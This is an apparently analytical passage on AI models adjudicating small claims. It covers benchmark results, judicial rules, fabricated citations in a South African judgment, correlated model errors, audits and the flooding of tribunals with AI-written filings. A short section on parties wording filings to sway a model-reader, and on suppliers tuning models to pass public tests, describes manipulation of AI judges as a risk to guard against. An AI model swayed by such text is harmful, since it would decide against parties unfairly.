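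The choice of model can matter just as much. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised people on whether to break a contract when they had a better offer and could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9 percent of the time. The models were advising one party rather than ruling on a case, but the results show that two models can each be consistent and still disagree almost completely. A court that changed its supplier might therefore start deciding similar cases differently without noticing.

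Posner and Saran suggest that AI could resolve low-stakes disputes under rules that people can apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. The proposal suits unpaid invoices better than the argument over the hallway. Its weakness is that judges would review only the decisions that someone challenged.

### Tests on real disputes

The two experiments used established facts and an answer fixed in advance. Tests on real disputes are closer to a tribunal's work, but researchers have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and they usually choose the human decision-maker's decision.

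#### Car insurance and domain names

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool to help a person decide disputes. The researchers tested it on 104 claims against car insurers before India's national consumer commission and 351 disputes over internet domain names. Three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, read a structured summary of each case and predicted which side would win and whether each demand would succeed.

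The simplest benchmark is a program that always picks the side that wins most often. In car cases, it would always pick the insured person and be right 66 percent of the time.

| What the models predicted | Best result | Always choosing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, car insurance | 80% | 66% |
| Winner, domain names | 73% | 67% |
| Each demand, car insurance | 63% | 60% |
| Each demand, domain names | 63% | 58% |

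The 80 percent came from a majority vote of the three models after each had rated every argument as strong or weak. Rating the arguments first helped, but the models were barely better than the benchmark at predicting which demands would succeed. This is a serious limit in a small claim, where the painter needs to know whether she will get $400, $250 or nothing.

The models also favoured complainants. In the domain name cases, even the setting with the most balanced results identified only 31 percent of the cases that respondents had won. Overall accuracy can hide this because respondents won only a third of the cases.

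Even these modest scores may overstate how well the models decide cases. Pawar and colleagues made the summaries from the published decisions, so even with the rulings removed, the facts were still the decision-maker's account. They also left out car insurance disputes with no clear winner. For the car insurance disputes they kept, the models produced part of the answer key. A majority of the three models decided who had won by reading the decisions, and GPT-4o-mini decided which demands had succeeded.

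The domain name data also leave out uncontested complaints, the most common kind in that system. Pawar and colleagues began with 3,681 disputes and kept only the 351 in which the respondent had formally replied, so their test does not show how a model would handle a complaint that nobody contests.

#### Predicting which rulings an appeal court will reverse

A model could also help correct errors by flagging rulings that look wrong. *AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) matched 10,000 Chinese civil judgments with the appeal rulings that followed. The cases covered 91 kinds of dispute, most often private loans, and the appeal courts had reversed half of the judgments. Twenty models had to predict the reason for any reversal, such as a mistake by the first court about the facts or the law.

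Huang and colleagues scored the models on the F1 scale, where 100 is perfect. A model loses points for predicting reasons that did not apply and for missing ones that did.

| Model | No new information on appeal | New information on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 44.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.5 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.6 | 44.8 |
| Small Qwen3 model trained on these cases | 56.1 | 63.5 |

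No off-the-shelf model reached an average of 50 across the two groups. A small model that the researchers had trained on similar appeals outscored them all, so some of the difficulty may lie in learning how Chinese appeal courts behave. Scores were higher when someone had submitted new evidence or other new information, but the two groups contain different cases, so the new information may not be the reason.

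A reversal on appeal is better evidence of error than a disagreement between a model and a judge, because a higher court has examined the case. But the higher court can also be wrong, and the data cover only rulings that someone appealed. A model trained on these data would learn to spot the kinds of mistakes that people already challenge. It might do worse on the mistakes that losing parties overlook, which are the ones a tribunal most needs help finding.

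These results describe models from 2025 or earlier. The rise in the accident case from 50 percent for GPT-4.1 to 100 percent for GPT-5 is a good reason to expect current models to do better on the Indian and Chinese cases too. A useful new test would give a current model and several judges who had not seen the outcomes the same several hundred small claims, with the parties' original messages and photographs. The disagreement among the judges would show how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from the model.

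### What judges may leave to AI

Most official rules let judges use AI for help but forbid them from letting it decide the case, no matter how accurate it is.

Australia has the bluntest rule. The judicial conduct guide of March 2026, quoted in a speech by the president of the country's Administrative Review Tribunal, states: "Judges must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making." The ban does not cover supportive uses. British guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything they issue and warns them not to enter confidential information into public AI tools. China's 2022 opinion sets similar limits.

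The European Union regulates both judges and the AI software they use. Its AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are used in similar ways to resolve disputes outside the courts. Suppliers of high-risk systems must, among other things, design them to keep logs and allow human oversight.

In Canada, an older principle of public law leads to much the same result. A person given a decision by statute is presumed to have no power to delegate it. The law firm Torkin Manes explains that a statute can override this presumption, expressly or by implication, but that the substitute must then follow standards and rules that limit its choices. A province could therefore authorise software to decide some claims if it set the criteria. A fixed formula for late fees would easily meet this requirement, but a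 language model instructed to be fair would not.

Judges do use AI for the permitted tasks. Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge in Britain, disclosed that he had used it to summarise documents for a ruling. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and he said he had evaluated the arguments entirely himself. The disclosure gave the losing side a chance to look for anything the summaries had missed.

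Summaries are riskier than the rules imply. In one of the Indian insurance cases, the software's summary wrongly said the insurer had argued that the driver had a valid licence, a point that helped the customer. The model then rated the insurer's case as weak. A judge who relied on that summary could reason carefully and write the whole ruling herself but still misunderstand what the parties were disputing.

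#### FJL v TGO

A South African case shows how hard it is to enforce a ban on delegation. An acting judge ruled against a divorced father who wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one, and ordered that the children stay where they were while he appealed. Both sides' lawyers later agreed that the second of the acting judge's two judgments contained 11 faulty references. Some had the wrong citation, others attributed passages to the wrong case, and five paragraphs cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". The judgment also wrongly credited the mother's lawyer with supplying some of the references.

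Three judges heard the father's appeal. In *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026) wrote for himself and one colleague, found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. She would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. Her remarks are not binding, because the other two judges did not join them and the result did not depend on them.

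Opperman also looked for precedents in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and found no reported case in which a judge had handed the reasoning or the outcome to AI. Judges may rarely do this, or it may go unnoticed unless the software makes something up. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) reports that Opperman referred the acting judge to the legal profession's regulator, which can question him in a way that the parties cannot.

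The courts that have dealt with invented sources disagree about what should happen to the decision. Opperman considered the school dispute afresh, using real authorities, and reached the same result as the acting judge. In a ruling of July 2, 2026, which Opperman quotes, India's Supreme Court held that a decision relying on any invented precedent is no decision at all, even if the precedent made no difference to the outcome, and sent the case back. The Quebec court considered how serious the failing was and how it had affected the result.

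The Indian rule is the easiest to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it also punishes a party who did nothing wrong. If a tribunal correctly awarded the painter her 400 dollars but included one false citation, she would have to start again. Under Opperman's approach she would not, but that approach works only where the reviewing court can decide the whole question itself. A court on judicial review often has to return the case to the tribunal.

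Milo has a personal reason to doubt that it is always improper for someone other than the adjudicator to draft a decision. In 1999, as a trainee lawyer, he wrote the first draft of an arbitration award under the arbitrator's direction. The losing company tried to have the award set aside, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it. The parties had agreed to Milo's assistance, and the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. The same test could apply to an AI draft, but an arbitrator who asks an AI why it wrote a paragraph can't expect the answer to be the real reason, as he could with a trainee.

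### Decisions that software already makes

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* described an Estonian project to build a "robot judge" for small claims. Writers on AI and law have repeated the story since. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project or ambition. At the time, the ministry was using machine learning to develop tools that transcribe hearings and remove names from judgments.

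The ministry did plan to automate one kind of binding order, the order for payment that creditors in Estonia can seek through a simplified procedure. These claims made up around half of all civil cases, and one department of one courthouse handled them all. In 2022 its software already tracked deadlines and generated and sent out the documents, which nobody had to sign. Court officials still ran the procedure and did some checks by hand, for example on debtors' addresses. It makes sense to have a person check addresses, because missed notice is the main reason British Columbia's tribunal cancels default decisions.

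By March 2026 the procedure covered claims of up to 8,000 euros. The AI Justice Atlas (2026), an Oxford survey of national rules, calls it semi-automated and reports that computer-generated orders go out automatically, based on what the parties have submitted. In a payment order procedure, the debtor can generally object, and a court must then hear the dispute if the creditor pursues it. Objecting is much easier than appealing, but only for a debtor who has received the notice.

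England automates a different step. In its online service for money claims, a defendant can admit a debt and ask for time to pay, and an algorithm then sets the instalments the defendant must pay. If the painter's customer admitted owing her 400 dollars, the program could set the monthly payments without a judge, though either of them could ask a judge to reconsider.

The English design is safer than Estonia's in one respect, because the algorithm acts only after the defendant has answered. A mistake would usually mean that the defendant paid too fast or too slowly, and both sides would know about the order and could challenge it. An Estonian order can establish the debt itself without any response from the debtor. Neither system has to decide questions such as whether a painter did the job properly.

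## Problems that AI adds to online dispute systems

A government that let a language model decide disputes, such as whether a painter did her job properly, would still have to deal with missed notices and customers who don't respond. It would also have problems that older platforms had only in part, because one model could decide every case and the parties would have their own models.

### The same mistake in every similar case

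Suppose 18 tribunal members share the claims for unpaid work equally, and one of them wrongly believes that a spoken agreement never counts. About one in 18 claimants with a spoken agreement wrongly loses, and the other members' rulings expose the mistake. If a single model decides every case and makes the same mistake, all these claimants lose and no ruling contradicts it. Robodebt's averaging rule also repeated one error across hundreds of thousands of debts. Anyone who saw that rule could check it with a calculator, but a language model's misreading of the law appears only in its decisions.

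A uniform mistake is easier to correct, though. Once the tribunal knows that its model ignores spoken agreements, it can search its records for cases that involved them and reopen them all without waiting for anyone to appeal.

Buying AI models from several suppliers helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their mistakes matched, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

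Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably weak, so not all of the gap is error. But a claimant who loses before one model and appeals to another could lose again because both models make the same mistake.

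These tests did not involve legal disputes, and how alike the models look depends on the measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Correlated errors do not prove a shared flaw, though, since two forecasters who sensibly give every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave and which models and questions the researcher picks. A tribunal considering a second model should therefore test both on its own past cases and count how often they are wrong together.

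#### What a random audit can prove

Suppose outside reviewers decide 300 randomly chosen cases again without seeing the original results. If *p* is the share of all decisions that contain a serious error, the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>.

If *p* is 1 percent, this comes to 4.9 percent. So if the reviewers find no serious error, the tribunal can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases in an error-free sample gives approximately the same limit.

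A serious error rate of 1 percent would still mean 100 serious errors in 10,000 decisions. The reviewers would need to check about 3,000 decisions and find no serious errors to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

The audit can also miss a rare type of case. Suppose disputes over balcony furniture make up 0.5 percent of the caseload and the model gets every one of them wrong. A sample of 300 cases has a 22 percent chance of containing none of these disputes. The tribunal can reduce this risk by sampling each type separately and checking all the cases of the rarest types.

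Reviewers can make the same mistakes as the model, particularly if they learned the law from the same manual or use a similar model. Some of them should come from outside the tribunal and work without AI. Reviewers also need to look beyond the case file, which may not show that a notice never arrived. Phoning a random sample of people who lost by default would catch some of these missed notices.

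### When claims cost almost nothing to write

In October 2026, Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's Court of Appeal, ruled in the case of a man who had no lawyer and had prepared his submissions with AI. Mach's *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (2026) quotes her warning that "judges are a limited human resource". Griffin described long, incomprehensible filings and suspected that AI had written at least some of them.

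In August 2025, when University of Ottawa law professor Amy Salyzyn wrote *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* for Slaw, she had not heard of courts overwhelmed by new claims, although some tribunals were receiving longer submissions. By October 2026, judges and tribunal members were telling her that AI had added significantly to their work. In 2025 she also listed 17 Canadian decisions that dealt with suspect AI-generated legal references. Eight came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which already had a growing backlog. The tribunal publishes its final decisions, so its problems may just be easier to find.

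Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged invented citations in 186 decisions by early July 2026, up from about 111 in March, according to Macintosh Zheng's *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (2026). Two-thirds of the 249 bodies had no AI policy, and 19 required parties to disclose AI use. But Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, says in Mach's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts* (2026) that many people ignore the requirement or do not realise that they have used AI.

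#### Is AI causing the increase?

The most detailed filing statistics come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that people without lawyers filed 16.8 percent of non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal year 2025, compared with a long-run average of 11 percent. By mid-2025, these cases generated 158 percent more docket entries, such as motions and orders, in their first 180 days than before capable AI models appeared. An AI detector flagged 1 percent of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

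Shah and Levy acknowledge that they cannot prove AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to the models at the same time. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. It also questions the detector's accuracy. The timing objection is a good one, but false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 18 percent, since the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints written before the AI period.

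Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous financial year. Its president, Adam Hatcher, expected its workload to have grown by more than 70 percent in three years. He said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) also mentions limited budgets and more applicants without representation, although AI may be one reason people represent themselves.

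British employment tribunals received 39 percent more single claims in 2025/26 than the year before, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026). AI may have contributed, but the cause can't be determined from the count alone, because the same increase could have occurred if employers had treated more people badly.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) coined the term "agentic flooding" for surges in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strain a public service. They collected 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions, but included only those that officials or a reputable source had blamed on AI, so the collection cannot show how common flooding is. In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI to write text with little effort, and they almost always handled the rest of the process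 themselves. The data do not yet show software filing claims on its own.

Requests became longer and more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. The increases in length and number multiply, so if a tribunal receives 40 percent more claims and the average file doubles in length, it has 2.8 times as much to read.

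#### Better access or just a longer queue?

More claims can be a good thing. A painter who would once have given up on the 400 dollars she was owed can now ask a chatbot to draft the claim, and her customer can ask one to explain the summons. Samantha Thompson, the borrower in Utah, might have learned of her deadline in time by showing a chatbot a photo of the papers. If AI helped more people respond to claims, it could reduce default decisions.

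So far there is little sign that AI helps people win. *The New Pro Se*, a second study of American federal courts, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting won no more often than others and were more likely to be dismissed. First-time filers wrote a disproportionate share of them, so inexperience or weaker cases may explain the difference. But Georgetown Law notes that in Shah and Levy's data, people without lawyers now lose somewhat less often than before ChatGPT. Results might also be better in a small claims tribunal built for people without lawyers than in a federal court.

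A tribunal could check whether the additional claims filed with AI have merit by asking everyone who files whether AI helped them, promising not to hold the answer against them, and comparing how often claims succeed with and without AI help. If the AI-assisted claims succeed about as often as the others, the tribunal is reaching people who used to give up, and it needs more staff. If nearly all of them fail, better advice before filing would help more than extra staff.

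Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to turn to fees because fees are quick to introduce. But a 100-dollar fee would deter a painter with a valid 80-dollar claim over a paint sprayer, and it would do nothing about the larger problem of 4,000-page letters. Limits on length would address that problem. A form could give the painter one short box for each disputed fact and require a link for every case she cites. Software could then check that each case exists and let her correct mistakes before anyone else reads the filing.

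Once parties know that a model will read the file, some will write to sway the model rather than to inform a judge. Companies with hundreds of cases have the best chance of learning what works. Outside testers can check whether wording sways the model by rewording a file without changing the facts. The tribunal should also keep the parties' text separate from the model's instructions.

### Does the person approving a draft check it?

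Official rules, like the AAA's requirement for a human signature, rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Courts have published very little about how often people catch them. In one of the few documented pilots, 22 judges at Quebec's Superior Court used Microsoft's AI tools from December 2025 to March 2026. Mach's *Canadian Lawyer survey* (2026) reports fewer than ten documented hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 893 sessions. Of the judges who answered a survey, 84 percent said the tools were useful and did not reduce their independent judgment.

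Those results are encouraging, but the count would leave out any hallucination that no judge noticed, and people are bad at judging whether they rely too much on a tool. The court itself listed overreliance as a risk. It also barred the judges from using the tools to draft rulings, so the trial could not measure how well judges correct AI drafts. In Michigan, the agency later reversed many fraud findings even though staff had been involved.

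No court appears to have tested how time pressure affects the checking of AI drafts. Time pressure is a concern because judges in a hurry make mistakes even without AI, as a few did in the war crimes experiment. If a proper check takes 40 minutes and a member has 15, she can read the draft but not the evidence, and a draft that misstates the evidence may read as smoothly as an accurate one.

Checking can also add mistakes. Let *e* be the share of drafts with the wrong result, *c* the share of those that members correct, and *s* the share of correct drafts that they spoil. The share of wrong final decisions is

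*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

If 5 percent of the model's drafts are wrong, and members correct 70 percent of those but introduce errors into 1 percent of the correct drafts, about 2.5 percent of final decisions are wrong. If members are rushed and correct only 20 percent of the wrong drafts, while still introducing errors at the same rate, about 5 percent of final decisions are wrong, which is no better than the model alone.

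To show that its review is real, a tribunal would have to record at least:

- the complete draft, the model version and the instructions that produced it
- who the member thought should win, and how much, before she opened the draft
- which documents she opened and how long she spent on the case
- each change to the result, the sum or the reasons, and why she made it
- whether anyone later reopened or reversed the decision.

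The tribunal still could not tell from these records whether an unchanged draft was right. To test how often members miss errors, it could plant errors in drafts for closed cases, where no party is at risk, and slip those drafts into members' work. If members missed 12 of 40 planted errors, the true share they miss would probably lie between 18 and 45 percent. The tribunal could also give a random half of the members less time, to measure how much haste affects that share.

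The note members make before opening the draft can also be used to test whether the draft influences them. Members would decide before seeing the draft in a random half of cases and after seeing it in the rest. If they agreed with the model in 88 percent of the first group and 98 percent of the second, the draft was probably changing their decisions in about one case in ten.

### Depending on the supplier

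Quebec's Superior Court warned that the behaviour of AI tools "can change following platform updates by the underlying provider". If a supplier adjusts its model in March to make it more agreeable, the model might begin to accept weak excuses for late payment. A painter seeking payment could then lose a case in April that she would have won in February, even though the law has not changed. An audit finished in February would not catch the problem, because the reviewers tested the earlier model.

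The company that supplies a court's AI model can also be a party to a dispute before that court. If the supplier sells subscriptions, for example, its model could end up deciding its own customers' refund claims. China's internet courts have a similar problem with the technology firms that appear before them. The simplest remedy is to send disputes involving the supplier, its owners or its main investors to a person who works without that model. Testers could also submit the same invented case with and without the supplier's name to see whether the outcome changes.

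Governments can also have a stake in disputes, as British Columbia does through its car insurer. A ministry that controlled the model's instructions could, without a judge's agreement, add a sentence telling it to count missing payslips against the claimant. The tribunal should therefore control the instructions, publish them and announce every change. Each decision could also carry a hash of the instructions, like the hashes China's courts use for evidence. Anyone could then compare it with the hash of the published instructions, although an outside auditor would have to confirm that the system used those instructions.

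The main remedies for dependence on a supplier cover different risks:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Undisclosed updates | Mistakes already in that version |
| Public set of test cases | Comparing versions and suppliers | Models that suppliers have tuned to pass the test |
| Independent auditor with secret test cases | Tuning, and slanted instructions | Rare cases, and pressure from whoever pays the auditor |
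| Second model from another supplier | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that both models make |

Fixing the model version is the best first step, because every other check depends on the model staying the same. The supplier may eventually withdraw that version, so the contract should guarantee access for a minimum period, or the tribunal should choose a model it can download and run itself. Before switching to a new version, the tribunal could run both versions on several hundred old cases and have people examine every result that changed.

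Using a second model to check the first is the weakest remedy if it replaces human auditors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. A second model is more useful for flagging disagreements for a person to examine, as long as the tribunal also audits cases where the two models agree.

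Few courts could do all of this alone. Quebec's Superior Court has no AI expert, and Quebec's Court of Appeal says it lacks the people and money to evaluate these tools properly. The Court of Appeal barred its judges and staff from using AI legal software after its experiment raised many concerns. A national body could maintain the secret test cases and audit many tribunals, and it could also find out when several of them depended on the same model.

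### When software represents both sides

Suppose the painter's AI agent orders 40 litres of exterior paint from a shop's agent, but interior paint arrives. The agents' contract could name an AI adjudicator, which would read the order and messages and release a deposit to the winner within seconds. The facts might be easier to establish than in a dispute over peeling paint, because the agents would have a complete record of what they agreed.

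But the painter bears the loss, not the agents, and she may never have seen the clause that named the adjudicator. If one supplier's model runs both agents and the adjudicator, all three may misinterpret the same word in the order. The painter should therefore receive the decision and the reasons directly, in language she can follow.

A painter who loses a dispute with a shop over a deposit on paint could appeal to a larger panel of AI models. The appeal would be quick, but the panel could repeat the adjudicator's mistake. A human arbitrator would be more independent but would probably cost more than the paint. A court could refuse to enforce an unfair result, but if the deposit has already gone to the shop, the painter would have to sue to get it back.

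Agents could also overwhelm the appeal body. If appeals are free, an agent might challenge every loss. The family lawyer Russell Alexander warns in Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce* that automated demands could turn a separation into a contest of endurance and drive up legal fees. Digital identity checks, which Schmitz and colleagues recommend for public services, would let an appeal body limit each owner's appeals, however many agents the owner runs.

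The rules could also require the painter to confirm the appeal herself and pay a small deposit, which she would get back if she won. A person would then decide the appeal from the agents' records. For losses too small to justify even this process, the appeal body could have people re-decide a random sample of cases and refund everyone affected by any mistake they found.
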